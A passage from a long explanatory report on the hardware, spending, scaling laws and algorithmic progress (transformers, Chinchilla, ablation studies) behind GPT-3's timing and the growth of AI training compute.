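A model must also fit in the chips' memory. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The largest V100 holds 32 gigabytes, so storing one copy of the model takes 11 of them. Training needs much more memory for intermediate results and corrections. Chips that share a model have to keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle.

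PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer, carried about 32 gigabytes a second in 2011 and only 128 in 2023. NVIDIA therefore built its own link, NVLink, which carried 160 gigabytes a second for each P100, 300 for each V100 and 600 for each A100. By 2020 its switches could connect 16 A100s at full speed, with a combined 640 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA (2020). Google built similar links for its TPUs and trained PaLM on 6,144 chips. Separate servers must still communicate over slower networks, so developers try to divide a model so that most traffic stays on the fast links.

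### How fast the price fell

The best-known measurement of price-performance comes from Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), who compiled data for Epoch AI on 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They found that 32-bit computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For 26 GPUs common in machine-learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years. The difference was not statistically significant, and they suspected it arose because researchers had begun to buy better chips.

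A 32-bit measure leaves out the tensor cores, which are the main reason to buy a V100. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also looked at 16-bit speed for the 91 GPUs with available data and found a similar rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues count the tensor cores and cover NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. In their data, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 40.8% a year, doubling about every two years, and 32-bit speed per dollar grew by 31.3% a year. Raw 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, but speed per dollar grew more slowly because launch prices doubled about every five years.

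Claims of far faster progress often leave out the price or mix different kinds of arithmetic. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has spoken of a 25-fold improvement every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such figures compare 16-bit speed on older chips with 4-bit speed on newer ones. The resulting rate is nearly double the one they find.

Epoch AI has estimated how much performance buyers got for the average dollar they spent on AI chips from 2023 to 2025. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one. By this measure, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell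 chip, the GB300, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar.

The average depends heavily on NVIDIA's profit margins. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100. But Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay NVIDIA, so an outside buyer would see a smaller gap.

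### GPT-3 on the chips of four different years

A chip-year is the work one chip does in a year. The number that a training run needs is

chip-years = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds in a year)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Epoch gives a range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training, and this calculation assumes 30% for every chip. At that rate, a V100 does 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 3.16 × 10^7 ≈ 1.18 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Training GPT-3 requires 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take about 265 chip-years, or about 3,200 V100s running for a month. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on V100s.

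| Chip | Year | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory | Chip-years for GPT-3 | Rough cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.95 (32-bit) | 6 GB | 8,400 | $32 million |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 (16-bit) | 16 GB | 1,560 | $7 million |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 (16-bit, matrix units) | 16 or 32 GB | 265 | no comparable price |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 (16-bit, matrix units) | 40 or 80 GB | 106 | $0.7 million |

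The costs spread each chip's price over two years of use, as Epoch does, so they equal chip-years × price ÷ 2. The K20X's launch price of $7,699 deserves some caution because it comes from AskGeek's *NVIDIA Tesla K20X videocard review*, a page on a specification-listing site. The other two prices are calculated from Epoch's comparisons. An A100 has about 32% of the speed of an H100 and about 63% of its performance per dollar, and an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so an A100 comes to 0.32 ÷ 0.63 × $26,000 ≈ $13,000. The same method gives about $9,000 for a P100. These two prices are in 2025 dollars and the K20X's is in 2012 dollars, so the cost, adjusted for inflation, fell more steeply than the table shows.

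The sum covers only the chips. A developer also pays for servers, networks, buildings, electricity and staff, and for the failed runs that come before a successful one. The sum also assumes that someone else uses the chips for the rest of the two years.

By this estimate, the cost fell about tenfold between 2016 and 2020, compared with threefold on Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's trend. The matrix units account for most of the difference. The A100 is only about five times as fast as the K20X on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but doing matrix arithmetic on 16-bit numbers adds a further factor of 16.

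Assuming that every chip runs at 30% of its peak speed favors the older ones. A K20X has 6 gigabytes of memory and no 16-bit arithmetic, so at four bytes per parameter it would take 117 of them to hold one copy of GPT-3. Those chips would have had to exchange results over PCIe, perhaps a tenth as fast as V100s could, and would have been idle much of the time. According to Epoch, supercomputers often reach only 5% to 20% of their peak speed on their usual work. At 5%, GPT-3 would have taken about 50,000 chip-years on the K20X and cost nearly $200 million in chips. It isn't clear that anyone could have made the run work, since the software for dividing one model among thousands of GPUs came later.

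### Whether cheaper chips explain the timing

Price-performance improved too steadily to explain a sudden change by itself. By the same formula, training GPT-2 would have taken less than two years on a single V100, compared with 265 years for GPT-3. The V100 had been on sale since 2017, before OpenAI announced either model, so better chips explain very little of the jump in training compute between them.

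Cheaper computation also explains only part of the growth in training compute since 2020. Epoch AI finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year, much faster than performance per dollar, and developers made up most of the difference by spending more. The timing of capability gains doesn't match that of price improvements either. The acceleration in model capabilities that Epoch dates to about April 2024 began while performance per dollar was almost flat.

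One argument for the importance of chips is that the matrix units were a roughly eightfold jump rather than steady progress. Without them, the ordinary trend would have needed about seven more years to bring GPT-3 down to the same price, which would put it around 2027. That is a strong reason to think the matrix units made GPT-3 possible when it came. They explain its exact date less well, since they had already been available for three years. They were also partly a result of earlier progress in AI. Epoch describes a cycle in which researchers find that their models tolerate less precise numbers, and chip makers then build hardware for those numbers. Methods that suit the available chips also attract more research, which makes it hard to credit the gain to chips or AI research alone.

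Another defence is that steady growth can cross a threshold. If a project is worth $1 million to a developer and its cost halves every two years, the developer waits until the cost falls below $1 million and then goes ahead. This argument works best for chatbots. At 30% utilisation, an A100 could produce a 500-token answer from a model the size of GPT-3 in about two seconds, while a K20X would need two and a half minutes. Real services use less of a chip's peak speed, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every token, but the gap would still be large. A free chatbot for 100 million people would have been very hard to pay for at 2012 prices.

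Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games, and could switch production to new designs. Developers could not simply have bought gaming GPUs, which lack the fast links that large training runs need. But the existing industry helps explain why the supply of AI chips could grow so quickly once demand rose, though it does less to explain why demand began rising in 2022.

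For training, the threshold depends on how much a developer is willing to spend. By the figures in the table, a developer with $7 million for chips could have paid for GPT-3's computation in 2016, while one with $700,000 would have had to wait until 2020. A budget ten times larger therefore makes the computation affordable four years earlier, or about eight years earlier on the trend of Hobbhahn and Besiroglu. Several technology companies could have afforded $7 million in 2016, even if the true cost was a few times higher. But the transformer did not exist yet, and they had little evidence that a model a hundred times larger would be worth the money.

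## Scaling laws and the decision to spend more

According to Epoch AI's current figures, the compute used to train frontier language models, the leading models of their time, grows fivefold a year, while the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold. The compute each dollar buys therefore grows about 1.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 3.5). Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth in compute are measured with logarithms. Higher spending accounts for about 78% (log 3.5 ÷ log 5), and cheaper computation for about 22%.

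### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth since 2018 by how developers achieved it, using models whose training runs ranked among the ten largest. The shares in the table come from the logarithms of the growth rates.

| What grew | Growth per year | Likely range | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | about a quarter |
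| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | about two fifths |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | about a third |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | |

The three factors multiply to only about 3.6 because some models are missing figures. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

Developers pay for every chip for every hour of a training run, so using more chips or training for longer costs more. Newer chips also cost more than the ones they replace, so part of the gain in speed comes from higher spending. Google used 800 GPUs in 2016 for a program that searched for better network designs, and Meta used 16,384 much faster ones in 2024 for its language model Llama 3.1 405B, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier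 language models grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year after 2020.

Developers have also learned to keep their chips busier, but this seems to matter much less. Epoch AI had utilisation figures for only 22 models, and among those, utilisation rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year. That would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute, with a range from zero to 12%.

### How fast training compute grew

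Earlier measurements gave very different rates. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) compared 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that took less than a week to train on two gaming GPUs. The largest was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program DeepMind announced in 2017. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between them, doubling every 3.4 months, compared with about every two years before 2012. OpenAI thought this happened mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

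In 2021 Alex Lyzhov extended the data and found that growth had nearly stopped. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Zero, which was so far above the trend that growth looks very fast in data that end with it and very slow in data that start from it.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems and fitted separate trends to large and ordinary ones. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months. After 2010, it doubled about every six months for ordinary systems. From late 2015, a few companies trained large models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and the compute used for these models doubled about every ten months. The data included fewer than 20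 of them, and Sevilla and colleagues weren't confident that they formed a separate trend.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It left the most extreme AlphaGo programs out of its main trend for the largest models, because those programs had used most of their computation to play simulated games. It recommended a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year for AI in general. The computation used to train notable language models had grown faster, about 9.5-fold a year since June 2017. For the largest language models, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest systems in other fields.

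GPT-3 used far more computation than earlier language models, but it was only a small step up for AI as a whole, since DeepMind had already used at least half as much on the game of Go in 2017.

### The scaling laws of 2020

Four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how much language models improve with more computation. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured the models' loss on text not used in training. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%.

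When a developer has enough text and picks the right model size for the budget, the result fits a simple formula:

loss ≈ (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11% (10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. These returns are poor, but the formula held over about eight orders of magnitude of training compute.

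The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A developer could therefore expect to gain more from a bigger budget than from months of adjusting the layout. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computation to train a larger model. With ten times the computation, they would make the model about five times as large and use only twice as much data. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla later showed that this was far too little data.

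GPT-3 roughly followed the formula. Its loss was 1.73, about 25% lower than GPT-2's 2.3, and the formula predicts a 22% fall for a 160-fold increase in training compute. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) concludes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but it mixes units. Its figure for GPT-2, about 3.3, uses logarithms to base 2, while its figure for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms.

Branwen argues that a 25% reduction can account for the large difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the errors readers notice most contribute very little to the average error. If one model guesses at random between "he" and "she" and another always picks the right one, any reader would see the difference, but it changes the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character, at a stage when the total is one or two bits. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, most of what remains to be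 learned, including facts and reasoning, is similarly noticeable to readers but has little effect on the average.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and finds an exponent of about 0.05 in nearly all that use a formula of this form. Other researchers add a constant for the loss that no model can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The rest of the loss then falls faster, by about 30% for every tenfold increase in computation in one such fit (an exponent of about 0.15). Kaplan and colleagues also expected their curve to flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, cautions that such laws may have different slopes outside the range in which researchers have tested them.

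### Estimating the result of a large run

A developer who trusts a scaling law can treat a large training run as an investment. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses and uses it to predict the large model's loss. Without a scaling law, the developer would have to pay for the whole run before finding out whether it was worthwhile. The small runs are cheap. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay written soon after GPT-3 appeared, cites an estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's computation. A test run with a ten-thousandth of that computation would cost about $500.

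According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the largest of the smaller models took about as much compute to train as GPT-2. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

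A customer can learn little from a model's loss, so OpenAI also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write programs. It used the problems it had written to test Codex, left out the 15 hardest, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI made good predictions for most of the groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Other abilities were harder to predict. On a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, OpenAI's earlier models did worse the larger they were, but GPT-4 did very well.

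OpenAI made its published forecast of GPT-4's loss after the training run had started, so these forecasts don't show that scaling laws persuaded the company to train the model. It may well have made other forecasts earlier. A scaling law greatly reduces the risk of paying for a huge model that turns out no better than a small one, but it can't predict how much anyone will pay for a model with a lower loss.

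### Belief and capital

Some writers think that the ingredients of GPT-3 had been available for years, and that it was built only once someone believed in scaling enough to pay for it.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the historical case for relying on computation. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computation eventually did much better. In 1997, for example, a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation, so he mainly argues for choosing methods that improve as chips do, and gives no particular reason to buy a hundred times as many chips now.

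Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* goes further, arguing that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour just by training larger versions on more data. In Branwen's view, Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips, money and people to build GPT-3 but didn't believe the hypothesis. DeepMind expected to need a series of separate inventions, and Google Brain preferred projects that would soon be useful in products. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, who said that the ideas behind neural networks already existed, but that people lacked the data and computation, as well as the conviction that combining them with those ideas would work.

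OpenAI had that conviction but needed money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company on 22 July 2019, five months after OpenAI presented GPT-2. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computation and would rather license its technology than shift its focus to building a product. Microsoft (2019) announced that the two companies would build a computing platform of unprecedented scale. If GPT-3's computation cost $5 million, that would have been 0.5% of the investment.

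The order of events suggests that published scaling laws did not prompt the increase in spending. Microsoft invested in OpenAI six months before Kaplan and colleagues published theirs, though OpenAI may have shown Microsoft early results. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had reported in 2017 that models improve predictably with scale, but nobody responded by training a model as large as GPT-3. GPT-2 was probably better evidence for an investor than a scaling law, since anyone could read its output.

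### Unused capacity

Once companies wanted to spend more, they could do so quickly because much of what they needed already existed. Newman's 2026 essay for Second Thoughts compares this to the World Wide Web, which spread fast in the 1990s because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI developers in 2022 could draw on an existing chip industry and huge amounts of digital text. Most office work had long been done on computers, so customers could use a language model without new equipment.

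Computerised work probably mattered most after ChatGPT's release. It let developers earn money from their models soon after release, which gave investors a reason to pay for the next, larger training run. If offices had still worked on paper, developers would have taken much longer to recover the cost of the same models.

Newman also claims that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, which looks high. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year after that. At those rates, quarterly sales grew about 60-fold between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, and would have had to grow another 17-fold in 2022 alone to reach 1,000-fold. Total capacity doesn't grow at exactly the same rate as sales, but the gap is large.

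Even with a smaller figure, unused capacity better explains how fast the boom happened than when it started, since chip factories, web pages and office computers were already plentiful in 2015.

### Why nobody trained GPT-3 earlier

Large companies could easily have paid for GPT-3. *Are we in an AI overhang?* roughly estimates that when the model appeared, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. The estimated cost of GPT-3's computation was about one eight-thousandth of one company's yearly total. Even if failed runs and salaries made the project several times more expensive, it would have been a small part of that company's spending.

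The chips were also available by 2017, when NVIDIA released the V100 and DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on Google's TPUs. But AlphaGo Zero's total computation is limited evidence that a large language model could have been trained then, because separate chips can play separate games with little communication, whereas the chips that train one large language model have to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that most developers before 2018 used less computation than they could have, and that growth slowed once training runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. GPT-3 used about 30 times that much computation.

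Methods were a more serious obstacle before 2017. The usual way to use more chips was to give each one different training examples and average the corrections they computed. After a certain number of examples, the average hardly improves, so further chips are wasted. OpenAI reports that this limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016, until researchers found ways to train with much bigger batches of examples. Kaplan and colleagues later found that the largest useful batch doubles with every 13% fall in loss, so more chips can be used as a model improves.

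The network design mattered too. Branwen thinks that recurrent networks, the main design for language before the transformer, would probably have worked as well, though at greater expense. Measurements by Kaplan and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Their recurrent networks predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but predicted later ones less well. A model that makes poor use of earlier text would probably have been worse at learning a task from examples in the request, GPT-3's most surprising ability.

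After 2017, lack of conviction becomes a much better explanation. The strongest evidence is how quickly DeepMind caught up. By the end of 2020 it had trained Gopher, which took about 1.7 times as much computation as GPT-3, though it didn't publish the model until a year later. DeepMind did this within about seven months of GPT-3's announcement, so it was probably not short of chips or methods, but it may have lacked a reason to try until GPT-3 appeared.

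There were good reasons not to scale up sooner, however. OpenAI estimated that the first transformer, which Google researchers built for translation in 2017, took 0.089 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 8 × 10^18 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 40,000 times as much. Few research managers would have approved such a jump without intermediate results, of which GPT-2 was one of the most important. Confidence in scaling depended partly on evidence, which took time and computation to produce.

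By a rough calculation, OpenAI's willingness to spend may have brought GPT-3 forward by one to two years. The 160-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took 15 months. It would have taken about 27 months at the 9.5-fold yearly growth of language models in general, and about 38 months at fivefold growth, so a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared between mid-2021 and spring 2022. The estimate may be too high, because another company could have made the same leap, or too low, because the 9.5-fold trend already includes GPT-3 and the models that developers built in response to it.

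## Algorithms: transformers, diffusion models and training methods

Nearly every well-known language model since GPT-2 is a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017. It replaced networks that read text one token at a time. By most measurements it was the largest algorithmic improvement of the period, but estimates of how much it reduces the computation needed range from about tenfold to several hundredfold.

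### How an LSTM reads a passage

Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token, updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and moves on to the next token. The hidden state is its running summary of the text so far. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997 and keeps a second list of numbers as its memory. At each token it calculates several gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and uses them to update the memory:

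new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new information

A third gate sets how much of the memory goes into the new hidden state, from which the network predicts the next token.

Researchers added the gates because older recurrent networks quickly lost information from earlier in a text. The gates only partly solved this. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of a piece of information remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. If the gate stays at 1, nothing is lost, but everything the network might need later has to fit into a fixed-length list of numbers.

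Speed was at least as big a problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, points out that a computer can turn all the tokens of a passage into numbers at once but must calculate the hidden states in order, since each depends on the one before. Working back from the errors during training has the same limitation. A passage of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row, however fast the chip, although the chip can process many passages in parallel.

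### How a transformer reads a passage

Researchers had already given recurrent networks a way of looking back at particular words, called attention, to make up for their poor memory. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the recurrence. A transformer processes a passage like this:

1. It turns every token into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position, because the steps that follow would otherwise ignore word order.
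2. For each token it calculates three further lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value the information it passes on.
3. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens and turns the results into weights that add up to 1.
4. Each token receives the weighted average of the values, and a small network then processes each token separately.

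The transformer repeats steps 2 to 4 in every layer. If q is the query of one token, k the key of another and d the length of each list, then

weight ∝ e^(q·k ÷ √d)

If only two tokens are available and they score 3 and 1, they get weights of 88% and 12%. In "she put the cup down because it was hot", the token "it" can give most of its weight to "cup". The distance between the two words hardly matters, because the information doesn't have to pass through a series of updates to get from one to the other.

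All these steps are matrix multiplications over the whole passage, which is the work that GPUs and TPUs do best. During pretraining, the transformer predicts each token using only the tokens before it. Because the true text is already known, it can make all 1,000 predictions for a 1,000-token passage at once. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) credits this with making it efficient to train language models on huge amounts of text. Writing new text is still sequential, because the transformer must produce each token before using it to predict the next.

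The number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so a passage twice as long needs four times as many. These comparisons were a small part of the total computation for models like GPT-3, but they become a large part for very long documents.

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation. Its English-to-German translations scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This was more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, and the transformer took much less time to train.

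### Latent diffusion

DALL·E generated a picture as 1,024 image tokens, one after another, while diffusion models work on the whole picture at once. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, usually over a few dozen steps.

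Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, repeatedly removes noise from a compressed version of the picture. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels takes 786,432 numbers, and Stable Diffusion's compressed version takes 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. A second network then expands the result to full size. The compression made the model small and fast enough to run on a good gaming computer.

### Chinchilla and the balance of size and data

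A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to favour larger models.

DeepMind found that this was wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), its researchers trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The best results came from increasing size and data equally, so ten times the computation should buy about 3.2 times as much of each. They fitted this curve, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens:

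loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that no model can remove. The next term is the error added by having too small a model, and the last is the error added by having too little data. For Gopher, these two terms are about 0.05 and 0.25. Most of its avoidable error therefore came from a shortage of text, and making the model larger could have lowered its loss by at most about 0.05. Chinchilla was smaller but trained on much more text. Its terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94 against Gopher's 1.99.

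By the same curve, that small difference means a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the computation. Chinchilla also beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on the MMLU exam, over 7 points more than Gopher.

The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups also found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, though one found that better text shifts the balance towards fewer tokens per parameter.

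The rule also ignores the cost of running the model after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that some developers train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, and the model was still improving.

Nobody corrected this basic mistake for two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that it made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs.

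### Algorithmic progress in published models

Many smaller changes came between these well-known ones. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure the combined effect of all these changes on pretraining. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They then fitted a Chinchilla-type scaling law, adding a multiplier on each model's parameters and tokens that grows at a constant rate with the year the model appeared. For example, if a 2020 model predicts text as well as a 2018 model that used twice as much training compute, the fit attributes a doubling in efficiency to those two years.

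Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The published paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, equivalent to a gain of between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

The most quoted figure from Ho and colleagues is that algorithms improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, though later papers often give the starting date as 2012. Ho and colleagues call the figure a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for 42%.

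"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" also uses Shapley values to estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement in prediction from one model to another. This method adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one lowers the error. More parameters and more data explain 60% to 95% of the improvement, and better algorithms explain 5% to 40%. The algorithms' share depends heavily on the starting point. Algorithms explain about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, but only about 7% from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. These shares are rough and leave out post-training, and the method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

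Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a more serious objection. The formula treats all developers as having equally good algorithms at any given date, when some are clearly ahead. A developer with better algorithms may choose to use less data because it can beat its competitors without more. The method will then underestimate the effect of extra data and overestimate progress over time. If the developers with the best algorithms also have the most data, the method will underestimate progress instead.

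Some evidence suggests that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In controlled experiments, loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit the exponent is about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the effect of time divided by the effect of data, Whitfill's first guess is that the estimate is about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, it would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill acknowledges that the two results could differ for many reasons. Anson Ho has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that the criticism may be devastating.

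### Testing the changes by experiment

Experiments avoid this problem because a researcher can change the algorithm and keep everything else fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using a method called ablation. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

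The efficiency gains were small. The modern method of representing each token's position improved efficiency by a factor of 1.44 over the original transformer's method. A newer activation function, the simple operation a network applies between matrix multiplications, gave a factor of 1.17. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps numbers in a manageable range to an earlier point in each layer. Adjusting the schedule that controls how quickly the parameters change made less than 5% difference.

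Multiplying the individual efficiency gains, including the switch from an LSTM to an early transformer, gives a total of 21.7. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM directly, it needed only 7.9 times less computation. For the changes made after 2017 alone, multiplication gives 3.55 and the direct comparison gives 1.33. The modern parts work well together, so replacing one does more damage than its real contribution would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Combining published claims of efficiency gains is therefore likely to give far too large a total.

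Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other papers. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. These bring the total to about 76, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Their explanation for most of the gap is that the transformer's advantage depends on the size of the training run. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

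transformer loss ≈ 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss ≈ 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

As training compute grows, the transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's (the slopes are 0.093 and 0.067), so an LSTM needs more and more extra compute to match it. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C to the power 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39, where C is the transformer's training compute. This means the ratio grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in C. By these curves, it rises from about 15 at 10^16 FLOP to a few thousand at 10^22. An early transformer without the later refinements has almost the same slope (0.089) as a modern one, so those refinements save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

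Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's also helps more as budgets grow, because the two rules lead to increasingly different models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the formulas rather than measuring it. They assumed that developers had followed Kaplan's rule, which is unclear for many models.

The combined calculation for 2023 uses a training compute of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was the trend for notable models rather than the very largest.

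| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. If this is right, much of the progress that researchers had attributed to a steady flow of new ideas came from a few old ones that became more valuable as models grew. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a simple example in which the field switches to transformers in 2018, invents nothing afterwards and only builds bigger models. If the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, researchers using the usual method would still measure algorithmic progress of about 39% a year.

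The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that recent mixture-of-experts models improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

### The weak point of the experiments

The main weakness of these experiments is that the training runs were small. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, some 65,000 times less than the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues report their total. An earlier version of the paper extrapolated further, to about 10^23 FLOP, which Epoch AI's newsletter calls heroic.

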